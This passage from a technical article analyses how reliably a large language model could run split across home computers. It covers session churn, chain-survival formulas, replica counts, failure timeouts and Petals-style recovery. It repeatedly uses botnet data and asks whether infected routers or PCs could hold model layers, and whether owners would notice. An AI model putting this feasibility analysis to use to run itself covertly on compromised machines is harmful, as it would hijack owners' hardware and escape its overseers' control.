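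This is a measurement error for someone counting bots, but it could still interrupt a chain, because a new address usually breaks connections that used the old one. The damage would be smaller than after a shutdown, since the weights and the KV cache would still be in the machine's memory. But every node at that provider would need to reconnect at the same time. Hajime was exposed to this risk on a large scale because nearly 40% of its keys came from a single Brazilian provider.

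### Routers and cameras can't hold the layers

Most of the devices in Hajime could not take part in layer-sharded inference. Herwig and colleagues found that 74.2% had the same type of processor, and about two thirds of those they could match with an internet scan were MikroTik routers. The flaws that Hajime and Mozi exploit are mostly in routers, modems, security cameras and video recorders.

Home routers and cameras have far too little memory to help run a large language model. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes up 1.75 GB at two bytes per weight, or about 440 MB if compressed to half a byte per weight. These devices typically have tens to hundreds of megabytes, and they need some of that for their normal work.

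Routers are also too slow. A layer of this size needs roughly 875 million multiplications per token. A router chip running at 600 MHz would take about 1.5 seconds to do them even if it did one per clock cycle, so a chain of 80 routers would need about two minutes per token. A botnet of 100,000 routers can flood a website because each one only has to send some traffic, but it can't replace a few graphics cards for running a language model.

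Routers also tend to stay on when nobody is using them, whereas people switch PCs off. Böck, Levin and colleagues estimated the daily size of Hajime and of Mirai, another botnet of household devices, and saw no weekly pattern like those others had reported for Windows botnets. The Hajime figures are therefore a poor guide to when a gaming PC would be available.

Sality and ZeroAccess are better guides, and suggest average sessions of between one and ten hours. But Karuppayah's measurements are from 2015 and don't record which machines had graphics cards. Infected computers may also be older than average. Conficker, for example, infected more users at its peak in countries where more people ran Windows XP or Vista. A PC with a powerful graphics card is more likely to be new and to belong to someone who notices when it slows down. It might stay online as long as the others, but its owner would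 probably find out sooner what was using the card.

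## How likely is a chain of machines to stay whole?

If machines come and go independently, a few short formulas give how likely a client is to find a complete chain and how long that chain will then last. Real machines aren't completely independent, but the formulas are a useful starting point.

Suppose a client runs the 70-billion-parameter Llama in ten stages of eight layers. Each stage has 14 GB of weights, which fit on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Assume also that the ten nodes behave like the largest group of SETI@home computers in the study by Javadi and colleagues, whose sessions averaged 4.62 hours and which were available 26% of the time.

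### How soon the first machine leaves

The simplest assumption is that a machine's risk of leaving stays constant, however long it has been on. If the average session lasts m hours, the probability that a node leaves during a short interval is the length of the interval divided by m. A chain with S stages is S times as likely to lose a node in that interval, so its rate of losses is

λ = S / m.

The average time to the first loss is m / S, and the probability that the chain is still whole after time t is exp(−λt).

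In the example, λ is 10 / 4.62, or 2.16 losses per hour, and the first loss comes after 28 minutes on average. A request that takes 20 minutes has a 49% chance of finishing without losing a machine, although each machine has a 93% chance of lasting that long. With 44 stages, the length Borzunov and colleagues estimated for BLOOM on gaming cards, the average time to the first loss would be about 6 minutes.

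If the machines differ, their individual rates add up, and the least reliable machines contribute the most to the total. Ten machines with 90-hour sessions, like those in one of the steadier SETI@home groups, would run for 9 hours on average before the first loss. Replacing one with a machine from the largest group would cut that average to 3.2 hours.

### Starting again from zero

Now suppose a job needs T hours of unbroken work and has to start again from the beginning after every loss. Each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λT), so the job takes e^(λT) attempts on average. An attempt ends when the chain loses a node or when the job is finished, whichever comes sooner, and lasts (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time:

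(e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

A two-hour job on the example chain would need about 76 attempts averaging 27 minutes each, or 35 hours in all. The total time rises exponentially with the length of the job, so a one-hour job would take 3.6 hours and a four-hour job about 111 days.

| Ten-stage chain | Largest group | Steadier group |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 4.62 hours | 90.22 hours |
| Availability | 26% | 84% |
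| Average time to first loss | 28 minutes | 9 hours |
| Chance that a 20-minute request finishes untouched | 49% | 96% |
| Average time for a two-hour job that restarts from zero | 35 hours | 2.2 hours |

These totals leave out the time needed to find a replacement and load its weights, so real totals would be longer. But a client rarely has to start over, because it still has all the text it has received. If the two-hour job consisted of six 20-minute pieces and the client saved the result of each, a piece would take 29 minutes on average and the whole job just under 3 hours, plus the time spent saving.

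### A node for every stage

A chain also needs all its machines to be usable at the same time. If each machine in a chain of ten is independently usable 26% of the time, all ten are usable together for about 45 seconds a year. A system built from such machines therefore needs replicas, additional nodes that hold the same stage.

With r nodes per stage and availability a, the probability that all the nodes for one stage are unusable is (1 − a)^r. The probability that the stage has at least one usable node is 1 minus this. All S stages must have one, so

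coverage = (1 − (1 − a)^r)^S.

The example needs 23 nodes per stage for 99% coverage, or 230 enrolled machines in total, of which about 60 are usable at any moment. The table shows how this changes with availability.

| Availability | Nodes per stage for 99% coverage | Machines enrolled | Usable at a time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 23 | 230 | 60 |
| 40% | 14 | 140 | 56 |
| 60% | 8 | 80 | 48 |
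| 70% | 6 | 60 | 42 |
| 84% | 4 | 40 | 34 |
| 90% | 3 | 30 | 27 |

A ten-stage chain needs between 60 and 140 home machines at 40% to 70% availability, the range that seems most defensible for such machines. Forty would be enough at 84% availability, but only about 4% of the computers Javadi and colleagues modelled were in the group that averaged 84%. A system would have to monitor around 940 computers to find 40 from that group.

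The number of nodes needed per stage grows slowly as stages are added. At 26% availability, a 44-stage chain needs 28 nodes per stage, only five more than a ten-stage chain, though the total is still 1,232 machines.

A chain of ten stages needs 60 usable machines because each machine holds only one stage. That is an average of six machines per stage, but chance spreads them unevenly, and one empty stage stops the model. If any machine could take over any stage, 99% coverage would require 68 enrolled machines instead of 230. But a machine can switch stages quickly only if it already has the weights. Downloading the 14 GB for one stage takes about 19 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, and the alternative is to store all 140 GB on every machine's disk.

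Even 99% coverage leaves gaps totalling about 1.7 hours a week. If the machines return at a constant rate, this would mean roughly three gaps a week of about half an hour each.

High coverage makes it likely that another node with the right weights is available to take over when one leaves, but it doesn't make the working chain last longer. The client still uses ten machines and loses one every 28 minutes on average. The replacement node won't have the lost part of the KV cache unless someone copied it there in advance.

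### Why running machines are better than new ones

The assumption of constant risk doesn't fit the SETI@home data, in which a machine becomes less likely to leave the longer it has been on. Under the Weibull distribution that Javadi and colleagues fitted to the largest group, a machine found running at a random moment will stay for about 20 more hours on average, more than four times the length of the average session. Half of such machines will stay for at least 8.4 hours. As in a snapshot of a file-sharing network, a machine found this way is more likely to be in a long session. The average time remaining is E[X²] / (2m), where E[X²] is the average of the squared session lengths and m is the average session length, so the few very long sessions raise it a lot.

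Yet the risk that the same machine leaves in the next minute is exactly what it would be if the risk were constant. Yao, Leonard and colleagues, in *Modeling Heterogeneous User Churn and Local Resilience of Unstructured P2P Networks*, give the probability that a randomly chosen running machine leaves within a time x as

(1 / m) ∫₀ˣ (1 − F(u)) du,

where 1 − F(u) is the share of all sessions that last longer than u. When x is very short, almost every session lasts longer than that, so the integral is close to x and the probability is close to x / m. The initial loss rate is therefore 1/m per node whatever the shape of the distribution.

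Suppose 1,000 machines are running and sessions average 4.62 hours. If the total stays steady, about 216 sessions end every hour. Only about 126 of those belong to the original 1,000 machines, because the others begin and end within the hour. The machines most likely to leave do so early, and the rest stay long enough to bring the original group's average up to 20 hours.

The table shows how much this matters for a chain of ten, using the Weibull curve for the largest group.

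| Machines in the chain | All ten last 20 minutes | All ten last two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, for comparison | 49% | 1.3% |
| All just switched on | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| Found running at a random moment | 59% | 9% |
| Already running for 24 hours | 83% | 33% |

The constant-risk formula slightly underestimates the chance that a chain of randomly chosen machines stays whole for a short request, but greatly overestimates it for a chain of new arrivals. A machine's risk of leaving falls from one in three per hour after its first hour online to about one in 18 per hour after a full day.

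A chain also loses nodes less often the longer it runs. If the client replaces each lost node with a randomly chosen running one, each replacement will last about 20 hours on average. The chain loses one node every 28 minutes at first, but only about one every two hours in the long run, because the machines that tend to leave quickly have already gone. The 28-minute figure therefore overstates the loss rate for a chain that has been running for days.

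### Choosing steadier machines

A client can do better than choosing machines at random, but it can also easily do worse. *Minimizing Churn in Distributed Systems* (Godfrey, Shenker and Stoica, 2006) compared ways of replacing failed nodes, using availability records from five systems that included Microsoft's office PCs and the Gnutella file-sharing network. Picking a random running machine worked surprisingly well, and picking the one that had been up longest worked better still. Always picking the available machine that ranked highest on something unrelated to reliability, such as network delay, produced more churn than picking at random.

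A fixed ranking does badly because the system keeps returning to the top-ranked machines, often soon after they come back online, when they are most likely to leave again. In one of Godfrey and colleagues' examples, machines passed a live stream to one another, and each chose which machine to receive it from. Searching among many candidates for the shortest delay raised interruptions by 86%. Choosing nearby machines with fast graphics cards makes sense for running a language model, so a client could easily run into the same problem.

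Accepting only machines that have been online for a long time leaves fewer to choose from. Under the Weibull curve for the largest group, about 24% of the machines running at a given moment have been on for at least a day. In the example with 230 enrolled machines, about 14 would qualify at any moment. Because they won't be spread evenly over the ten stages, every stage would have at least one only about 8% of the time. A client could instead prefer long-running machines and fill the remaining stages with whatever is available.

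The system could also choose more carefully which machines to enrol. Andrzejak, Kondo and Anderson (2008), in *Ensuring Collective Availability in Volatile Resource Pools Via Forecasting*, tried this on records from more than 48,000 SETI@home computers. They trained a simple statistical model on 30 days of each computer's history to predict whether the computer would be usable throughout the next four hours. They also split the computers into two halves by how often each one switched between usable and unusable, with the dividing line at about 7.5 switches a week.

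The researchers then picked groups of computers that the model expected to stay, and measured how often enough of them stayed. With no spares, the success rate fell exponentially as the group grew, as the chain formula suggests. But among the half of the computers that switched less often, 35% spares gave a success rate of at least 95%, even for groups of 1,024. In the other half, only the groups of 256 and 1,024 reached 95%, and they needed more than 45% spares.

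This is far better than 23 nodes per stage. The improvement comes partly from using machines that the model predicted would stay, and partly from having spares that could each replace any missing machine. A chain would get that second benefit only if its spares could load any stage, so the 35% figure is too low for a system whose machines each keep a single stage.

However, a computer that has been reliably available in the past may not stay that way. Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson (2008), in *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems*, simulated a calculation in which all the computers had to wait for each other every ten minutes. If one disappeared, the rest waited for it to come back. One method, which chose the computers with the highest availability over the previous two months, began to do much worse once the group reached about 300. The researchers traced this to a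 single computer that had been available throughout those two months but was almost completely unavailable during the test week.

Kondo and colleagues got better results by grouping computers by the hours of the week when they were usually available. This put the troublesome computer in a different group because it tended to be unavailable for long stretches. The method was often at least ten times faster than the alternatives. In a chain with spares, the client would replace such a machine instead of waiting for it, so one bad choice would cause much less delay.

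### When machines leave together

All the formulas so far assume independence, as does the model by Yao and colleagues, who state that users don't synchronise their arrivals and departures. But people in one region go to bed at similar times, customers of one internet provider lose their connections together, and an operating system update can restart many computers on the same night.

Some of this correlation helps. If ten office PCs are all on from nine to five, they form a complete chain for eight hours a day. If each is instead on for a random third of the day, all ten are on together for about 1.5 seconds a day on average. Machines in the same chain should therefore be on at the same times, while replicas of the same stage should be on at different times, so that some are on when the others are off.

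Some computers would suit this arrangement, but not many. Kondo and colleagues sorted about 50,000 SETI@home computers into five groups by their weekly patterns. Nearly 90% were in two groups, one mostly usable and the other mostly unusable. The other three groups, which had about 6,000 computers in total, had similar availability but opposite patterns. Some were usable for about 12 hours at a time while others were not.

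Ordinary daily cycles in availability reduce coverage only slightly if there are plenty of replicas. Kondo and colleagues found that availability in the time zone that includes France, Germany and Spain was about 20% below its peak between 9 pm and 6 am. In the eastern Americas, it dipped slightly during working hours. If availability in the ten-stage example spent half its time 20% below its peak and still averaged 26%, coverage with 23 nodes per stage would fall only from 99.0% to 98.6%.

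A stronger cycle would be much worse. If availability were 40% for half the day and 12% for the other half, the average would still be 26%, but coverage would drop to about 79%. The chain would be complete almost all the time in the first half and only 58% of the time in the second. Average availability alone therefore isn't enough to work out how many replicas a system needs.

A sudden loss of many machines is more likely to break the working chain than to remove every replica of a stage. *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) reports that PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research servers, lost about 20% of its machines within a few minutes on four occasions in the first half of 2004. If a random 20% of machines vanished in the ten-stage example, a working chain would have only an 11% chance of staying whole. But coverage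 would fall only to about 95%, so the client could usually put together another chain.

This would be worse if many of the machines shared one internet provider, as in the Hajime botnet. If a provider with 40% of the machines in the example had an outage, a randomly assembled chain would survive less than 1% of the time and coverage would fall to about 82%. Every interrupted client would also look for replacements at once, and the remaining machines would have to rebuild all the lost caches while taking on extra work.

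Replicas can't help with a failure that affects every machine. If a faulty software update stopped all the nodes for one day every three months, coverage could never exceed 98.9%, however many machines the system had. The coverage formula doesn't include this limit, so it implies that enough replicas can bring coverage arbitrarily close to 100%.

The evidence suggests that these large failures matter more than one would expect from how rarely they happen. Nath and colleagues studied failures in PlanetLab, in a set of 130 public web servers, and in a smaller research network. About 99% of the failures were small, but the largest 1% accounted for most of the time that data was unavailable. For one storage scheme on the web servers, data was unavailable for just as long after all the small failures were removed from the records.

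The large failures were also hard to predict. Machines that had often failed together in small incidents tended to do so again, but large incidents showed no such pattern. Placing copies on machines that had not previously failed together was therefore barely better than placing them at random. The researchers suspect that attacks, software bugs, overloaded machines and outages at large internet providers cause most of the big failures.

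Nath and colleagues also found that adding more copies gave sharply diminishing returns in storage schemes that need half of the pieces to survive. The effect was much weaker in schemes that need only a few surviving pieces. This is encouraging for a chain, because each stage needs only one working node among those that hold it. But the records come from centrally managed research servers and public websites, and they warn that correlation could be very different in peer-to-peer networks, where many machines disappear because their users leave.

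## What happens when a machine drops out mid-answer?

A ten-stage chain of typical home computers loses its first machine after about 28 minutes on average, often in the middle of an answer. The resulting delay depends on how quickly the client detects the loss and how much work the replacement has to repeat.

### Shutdown, sleep and a busy graphics card

When someone shuts a computer down normally, the operating system warns running programs, so a node has a moment to send the client a message. Data centres also use these warnings. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running language models across many servers, a server that receives a shutdown signal stops taking new requests and can finish the ones it already has, according to NVIDIA's *Fault Tolerance*. AMD's *Graceful shutdown* describes the same approach and gives as the reason that a server can't take back the part of an answer it has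 already sent.

At one token per second, a 500-token answer takes more than eight minutes, and the owner of a home computer is unlikely to wait that long. There isn't time to move the KV cache either. Some cloud providers give about 30 seconds' notice before they reclaim a machine. In that time, a 20 Mbit/s connection can carry 75 MB, which is the cache for only about 2,300 tokens in one eight-layer stage of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. A warning still helps, because the client can start looking for a replacement at once. But many owners give no warning, as Jia and colleagues found on their campus.

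If the inference program crashes but the computer stays on, the operating system normally closes the program's connections, and the machines at the other end get an error within moments. If the power fails or someone closes a laptop's lid, the other machines get nothing.

A machine that goes to sleep may also come back with old data. Suppose C, the third node in a four-node chain, goes to sleep at token 300. The client replaces it, and C wakes up when the answer has reached token 900. C may still have its weights, but its KV cache lacks the last 600 tokens. If C sent its unfinished result for token 300 to D, the fourth node, and D accepted it, D would add outdated keys and values to its own cache and spoil the rest of the answer. Nodes therefore need to check which request and token each message belongs to. Petals, which Borzunov and colleagues built for volunteers' machines, avoids most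 of this problem by closing the connection to a failed server, which ends that server's part in the answer.

A game or video call may slow a node down without knocking it offline. For a single request, the time per token is the sum of the times of all the stages. If each of ten stages takes 80 milliseconds, including the network, a token takes 0.8 seconds. If a game slows one stage to 800 milliseconds, a token takes 1.52 seconds, so the chain runs at about half speed.

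The effect is much worse for a chain that is working on many requests at once. BloomBee, the system by Chen and colleagues, divides a batch of requests into smaller groups so that each node can work on one group while other groups are elsewhere in the chain. With M groups and N stages, a batch needs

(M + N − 1) × T

for each token, where T is the time taken by the slowest stage. Once the chain is full, it therefore runs at the pace of its slowest node. In the example, it would finish a group every 800 milliseconds instead of every 80, so one person's game would cut the output of all ten machines by 90%.

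BloomBee gives slower graphics cards fewer layers and leaves out nodes whose connections would slow down the rest. However, it plans this from earlier measurements, so it doesn't account for an owner starting a game later. Petals has a similar weakness, since it measures a server's speed before the server first joins and then reuses the result. *Parallax* describes a system in which nodes publish new timings every one or two seconds. But each request keeps the same chain of nodes throughout, so only later requests can avoid a node that has slowed down.

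### How long to wait for a silent machine

A program that waits for a reply needs a timeout, after which it treats the other machine as lost. *HALO* (2026), a study of inference over unreliable wireless networks, notes that without a timeout, a single missing message can stall inference forever.

The operating system's default timeouts for detecting a lost connection are too long to be much use. Linux keeps resending unacknowledged data for at least 924.6 seconds, or more than 15 minutes, by default, according to documentation quoted in *TCP retransmissions* (2025). A node that is only waiting to receive has nothing to resend, and Linux's optional check on idle connections starts after two hours by default. These delays cause trouble in data centres too. In a talk at DevConf.US (2026), Sean McGovern described killing one part of an inference system that ran across five nodes. Minutes later,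 the other nodes still listed their connections to it as open.

Red Hat's *What value should I set for the tcp_retries2 parameter?* suggests cutting the number of resends from Linux's default of 15 to 3 on internal networks where fast recovery matters. It also warns that no single value suits every case, because a low limit makes connections less reliable on networks that lose data, such as the internet. Home machines connect over such networks, but the system still needs to detect quickly when they drop out.

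*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, no program can reliably distinguish a dead machine from a slow one. Where delays have an upper limit, the notes suggest contacting each machine regularly and treating it as failed if it takes more than twice as long to reply as the slowest reply so far. If the network never loses these messages, this rule eventually stops making mistakes. But one very slow reply raises the timeout permanently. The crawlers that tracked the Mozi botnet waited up to 62 seconds for an answer, and a single reply that slow would raise the timeout to more than two minutes.

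If the timeout is too long, the whole chain sits idle after a real departure, and if it is too short, the client abandons a working node and rebuilds that node's cache unnecessarily. Suppose a ten-stage chain produces one token per second, loses a machine every 28 minutes and takes a minute to recover. A 30-second timeout wastes about 1.8% of the time waiting for machines that have gone, compared with 0.2% for a 3-second timeout. But if each node pauses harmlessly for more than 3 seconds once in every 10,000 tokens, the 3-second timeout will cause a false alarm about every 1,000 tokens, and the unnecessary recoveries will take up about 6% of the time. The longer timeout is better here, and its advantage grows with recovery time.

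False alarms can also start with the machine doing the checking. In SWIM, a method for large groups of servers, members check each other and share reports of failures. An overloaded member can process a reply late, even though it arrived on time, and report the sender as failed. *Lifeguard* (2017) found that four overloaded members, 4% of the group, were enough to cause hundreds of false alarms even at members that were working normally. The paper's modified version of SWIM, also called Lifeguard, makes members account for their own slowness. With it, healthy members raised no false alarms until 32 others were overloaded at once. A PC running both a game and a stage of a model could be overloaded in the same way.

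Some detectors replace the fixed time limit with a suspicion score. They estimate how regularly a node's messages usually arrive and raise the score as the next message becomes overdue. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026) compares several of these with simpler timeouts. (◇P denotes a detector that eventually stops making mistakes.) A score is useful in a chain because the client could contact a possible replacement at a moderate score, which adds little overhead, and abandon the node only at a high one.

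### How Petals repairs a chain

Once the client gives up on C, it needs another node with C's layers. The replacement can rebuild C's KV cache from the activations that B sent to C. In Petals, the client records the inputs to each stage for this purpose.

If C fails, recovery works as follows:

1. The client closes its connection to C, bans C from its list of servers and retrieves the record of C's inputs.
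2. It looks for the fastest way to cover C's layers, 41 to 60, which may take one server or several.
3. It sends the whole record to the replacement. The replacement runs all the past tokens through its layers together, as in prefill, and so builds the missing KV cache.
4. If two servers share the layers, the outputs of the first become the inputs of the second, and the client saves them as the second server's record.
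5. If a replacement also fails, the client bans it and searches again for the layers that are still missing.
6. The client sends the current token through the repaired stage and on to D.

A, B and D have to wait, but they don't have to repeat any work because their caches are intact.

In the simplest version, each server returns its output to the client, which saves a copy and sends it to the next server. Borzunov and colleagues note that it is faster for each server to send its output to the next server and the client at the same time. The client and the next server can compare checksums afterwards to confirm they received the same output.

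The client's record for the 70-billion-parameter Llama grows by 16 KiB per token for each stage, so ten stages and 50,000 tokens need about 8 GB. The client can work out the first stage's inputs from the text, but the other 7.4 GB has to arrive over the network. The network can easily keep up if the text grows by a token per second, but if the request starts with a 50,000-token document, the transfer takes about ten minutes at 100 Mbit/s. The record is also lost if the client goes offline.

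The published software hasn't always matched the algorithm. In June 2024, a user reported that recovery failed when they disconnected a server in the middle of an answer (oldcpple, 2024, *Petals doesn't deal with server failure properly*). They were running a Llama-based model on ten gaming cards, with at least two servers for every layer. The replacement server inherited the disconnected server's record but counted its own position in the text from zero, so a check that compared the two stopped the program. One maintainer couldn't reproduce the error in about ten attempts, but later confirmed that the bug broke fault tolerance. The maintainers traced it to an earlier reorganisation of the code but hadn't fixed it at the time. After the user changed a few lines, interrupted answers matched uninterrupted ones. Code that runs only after a failure gets little use, so errors like this can go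 unnoticed for long periods.

### Finding another route

A Petals server can hold any group of consecutive layers, so there may be many ways to get from the first layer to the last. The client treats this as a shortest-path problem. Each server connects the layer where its group begins to the layer where it ends, and the length of the connection is the time that the server would take:

network delay + number of layers × computing time per layer.

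Suppose the client needs to cover 40 layers. One server holds all of them, takes 5 milliseconds per layer and has a network delay of 60 milliseconds, for a total of 260 milliseconds. Two faster servers hold 20 layers each, take 3 milliseconds per layer and have delays of 100 milliseconds each, for a total of 320 milliseconds. The client would choose the slower server because it saves a trip across the network.

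Servers report their own computing speeds, and the client measures the network delays. The client keeps searching for a route through the servers in the background, using D* Lite, an algorithm originally developed for robot navigation, where a planned path may turn out to be blocked. D* Lite repairs the existing route instead of calculating a new one from scratch, so the client can respond quickly when a server leaves.

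The formula doesn't include the chance that a server will leave, so it is the kind of fixed ranking that produced more churn than random choice in the tests by Godfrey and colleagues. Banning failed servers should reduce the problem, since the client won't immediately go back to a machine that has just failed.

### What the failure experiment measured

Borzunov and colleagues tested the recovery algorithm on a small version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters and 30 layers. They split it into four stages, each on its own GeForce 1080 Ti gaming card in the same computer. They simulated failures by resetting stages at random. A failure rate of 0.001 means each transfer of activations to the next stage had a one in a thousand chance of failing.

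The researchers compared the algorithm with two simpler methods. One uses ordinary KV caches and restarts the whole text after any failure. The other keeps no cache and runs all past tokens through the model at every step, so a failure loses only one step of work. The table shows the average speed over 50 runs, in steps per second.

| Text length | Failure rate | Restart from the beginning | No KV cache | Petals algorithm |
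|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 0 | 17.1 | 3.44 | 11.4 |
| 128 tokens | 0.0001 | 16.7 | 3.44 | 11.4 |
| 128 tokens | 0.001 | 12 | 3.44 | 10.6 |
| 128 tokens | 0.01 | 0.18 | 3.44 | 3.38 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.0001 | 11.8 | 0.89 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 7.76 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.01 | Not finished in an hour | 0.89 | 2.17 |

For 1,024 tokens, a failure rate of 0.001 cut the restart method's speed by 97% and the Petals algorithm's by 27%. At a rate of 0.01, the restart method didn't finish, while the Petals algorithm was still more than twice as fast as working without a cache.

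The restart results closely match the formula for jobs that start again from zero. With five transfers per token, the formula predicts 11.9 steps per second at a failure rate of 0.0001 and 0.47 at 0.001, and the measured speeds were 11.8 and 0.48. At 0.01, it predicts that 1,024 tokens would take about 900 trillion years, so a longer time limit wouldn't have helped.

The Petals algorithm slowed down far less because each failure added a roughly fixed amount of time. At a failure rate of 0.001, a run of 1,024 tokens would be expected to have about five failures, and it took 36 seconds longer than a run with none. That is about 7 seconds per failure, or the time for 75 normal steps.

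Restarting was faster than the Petals algorithm when failures were rare or the text was short. Without failures, the Petals algorithm was about 30% slower than ordinary caching, which the researchers attributed to less mature code. For a short answer on fairly reliable machines, restarting may be good enough.

These failure rates are per transfer, so comparing them with real departures requires assuming a generation speed. With an average session of 4.62 hours (16,632 seconds) and a speed of one token per second, a given stage has a 1 / 16,632 chance, or about 0.00006, of leaving during a given step. This is below the lowest failure rate in the experiment, at which the Petals algorithm lost no measurable speed. At that speed of one token per second, a failure rate of 0.001 would mean average sessions of 17 minutes, and 0.01 would mean 100 seconds.

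Ordinary departures are therefore milder than the experiment's harsher conditions, but brief network faults can also interrupt a transfer and may be much more common. Longer texts also have more departures. At this speed, a ten-stage chain would have about 0.6 departures on average while writing 1,024 tokens and about 30 while writing 50,000.

The experiment also left out most of what makes recovery slow on home machines. The cards were in the same computer with no limit on bandwidth, and the client never had to wait for a distant laptop to time out. The results mainly show how much computing the algorithm saves, and they don't include the time needed to send the record over a home connection.

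### The cost of replaying a long text

For 50,000 tokens, the record for one stage is 0.82 GB. Resending it takes 66 seconds at 100 Mbit/s and five and a half minutes at 20 Mbit/s. The longer time may be more realistic, because the client has to upload this data and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download.

The replacement also has to process the record. For eight layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 50,000 tokens, this takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, or 20 seconds on a card that sustains 50 trillion per second. The replacement can do some of this work while the rest of the record is still arriving, so on a slow connection the upload accounts for most of the delay.

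| Length of text | Record for one stage | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 16 MB | 1.3 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 10,000 tokens | 164 MB | 13 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.82 GB | 66 seconds | 5.5 minutes |
| 250,000 tokens | 4.1 GB | 5.5 minutes | 27 minutes |

At 250,000 tokens and 20 Mbit/s, replaying one stage takes almost as long as the average time before a new ten-stage chain loses another machine. The chain could easily lose a second machine before replacing the first, and would spend about half its time on repairs.

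Petals compresses each activation from two bytes to one before sending it, which halves these times. Borzunov and colleagues found no noticeable effect on the text. However, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that lower precision can make a model less accurate, and their own system uses only lossless compression.

The length of a replay also affects how long the client should wait for an unresponsive machine to return. Suppose the machine has gone to sleep and a replay would take 66 seconds. If the client waits 66 seconds before replacing it, the interruption will last at most twice as long as it would have with perfect foresight. Waiting is the right choice if the machine returns within that time. Otherwise, the interruption lasts 132 seconds, half of it waiting and half of it replay, when an immediate replacement would have taken 66.

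This rule limits the worst case, but for ordinary home machines the client should usually stop waiting sooner. Javadi and colleagues fitted distributions to the unusable periods of the largest SETI@home group. If those distributions are exponential, only about 7% of the interruptions would end within 66 seconds. Interruptions in the group that averaged 90 usable hours were mostly much shorter, so waiting makes more sense for those machines, especially if the replay would take five minutes.

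A similar calculation shows when replacing a slow node saves time. In the earlier example, a game added 0.72 seconds to every token, so a 66-second replay on another machine would make up for its delay after about 92 tokens. Because the slow node is still working, the client could keep using it while the replacement catches up.

Replay time also determines how much weight the client should give to a server's reliability. With average sessions of 4.62 hours and a 66-second replay, departures from one stage add an average of 4 milliseconds per token at one token per second. A server whose delay is 20 milliseconds shorter would then be a better choice than one that never leaves. If the replay takes five and a half minutes, the two are about equal. So the Petals route search, which considers only speed, is reasonable for short texts but not for very long ones.

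### Other ways to recover

Some newer systems save only the text. When a Dynamo server fails, the software sends the original request and the tokens generated so far to another server, which builds a new KV cache and continues from there (NVIDIA, *Request Migration Architecture*). At four bytes each, 50,000 tokens take up about 200 KB, compared with 0.82 GB for the activations of one stage. The feature is off by default (NVIDIA, *Request Migration*).

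*Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes a similar method for scattered machines that can each run the whole model. If a machine doesn't answer a request in time, the machine that forwarded it tries the next best one or does the work itself. Wrongly giving up on a working machine does little harm because at least one machine can always produce the answer. But the client of a layer-sharded chain can't fall back on its own computer, because it has only a small part of the model.

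A chain could also recover from the text alone, but the stages before the missing one would have to process that text again. *PipeBoost* (2025) reduces this work in a system that splits a model across several data-centre processors. Layers that still have their KV caches reuse the stored keys and values and calculate only what they need to produce activations for the next layer, so only the missing layers need a full prefill.

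On home connections, this would avoid the client's 8 GB record. It might not take much longer than a Petals replay either, because A could send later parts of the text to B while B sent earlier parts to C's replacement. If the links were equally fast, the total time would be close to the time for one link. But every node before the gap would have to use its graphics card and upload bandwidth for the repair, and the slowest node would limit its speed.

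When a machine leaves *Parallax*, its entry expires from the shared directory and later requests avoid it, but the paper describes no way to rebuild the lost part of an interrupted request's cache. Unless the system saves the text and restarts the request, the user has to do so.

Other systems copy the KV cache before anything fails. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) keeps the copy in a separate store and resumes each interrupted request from the last token saved there. Qian and colleagues' KevlarFlow copies each node's cache to another node with the same layers. They tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama in chains of four servers, connected at 1 Gbit/s. The replacement already had the weights and a copy of the cache, which avoided the replay, but recovery still took about 30 seconds on average because the remaining nodes had to find the replacement and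 reconnect to it.

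## What do spare copies cost?

A system can prepare for nodes leaving by duplicating a stage's weights, its KV cache or its computation. If another node has a copy of the weights, it can take over the stage, and if it also has a copy of the cache, it doesn't have to reprocess the text. If two nodes run the stage at the same time, one can leave without interrupting the answer. The weights never change, so each spare node only has to copy them once. The cache grows with every token, so its copy has to be updated throughout the answer, and a node that duplicates the computation has to repeat the work for every token.

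### Weights

At 4 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter Llama takes about 40 GB with overhead, so each stage of the ten-stage chain needs 4 GB instead of 14 GB. A new node can download that in just over five minutes at 100 Mbit/s, or in 27 minutes from another home computer that uploads at 20 Mbit/s.

Moderate compression seems to do little harm. When Borzunov and colleagues cut the weights of BLOOM from 16 bits to 8, its average score on three tests went from 70.1 to 70.3. The same change took OPT-175B from 75.3 to 74.9. They ran Llama 2 at 4 bits.

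If machines stay for an average of 91 days, as in SETI@home, a system with 230 machines has to replace two or three a day and send the new ones a total of about 10 GB. Graphics memory is a bigger burden than these downloads, but compression reduces it too. A 24 GB card can hold half of the compressed model and still have room for the cache of about 24,000 tokens. A chain then needs only two nodes, and at 26% availability a system needs about 36 enrolled machines instead of 230 for 99% coverage.

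Each machine could also keep all 40 GB on disk, which is less space than many current games take up. The machine could then load any stage within seconds, although the first download would take almost an hour at 100 Mbit/s.

Spare machines waste a lot of capacity if they sit idle. According to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), data centre operators routinely reserve spare processors to cover the minutes that a failed server takes to recover. In the 230-machine example, about 60 machines are usable at a time, so a single chain of ten would leave about 50 idle.

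Replicas that serve other requests avoid this waste. *Parallax* assembles a separate chain for each request from whichever nodes hold the right layers, so every copy of a stage can do useful work. However, the remaining nodes can take over a departed node's work only if they have enough spare capacity. If two nodes share the work of a stage and each is 80% busy, neither can do all of it alone. Qian and colleagues rely on the observation that processors in production often run at only 50% to 60% utilisation.

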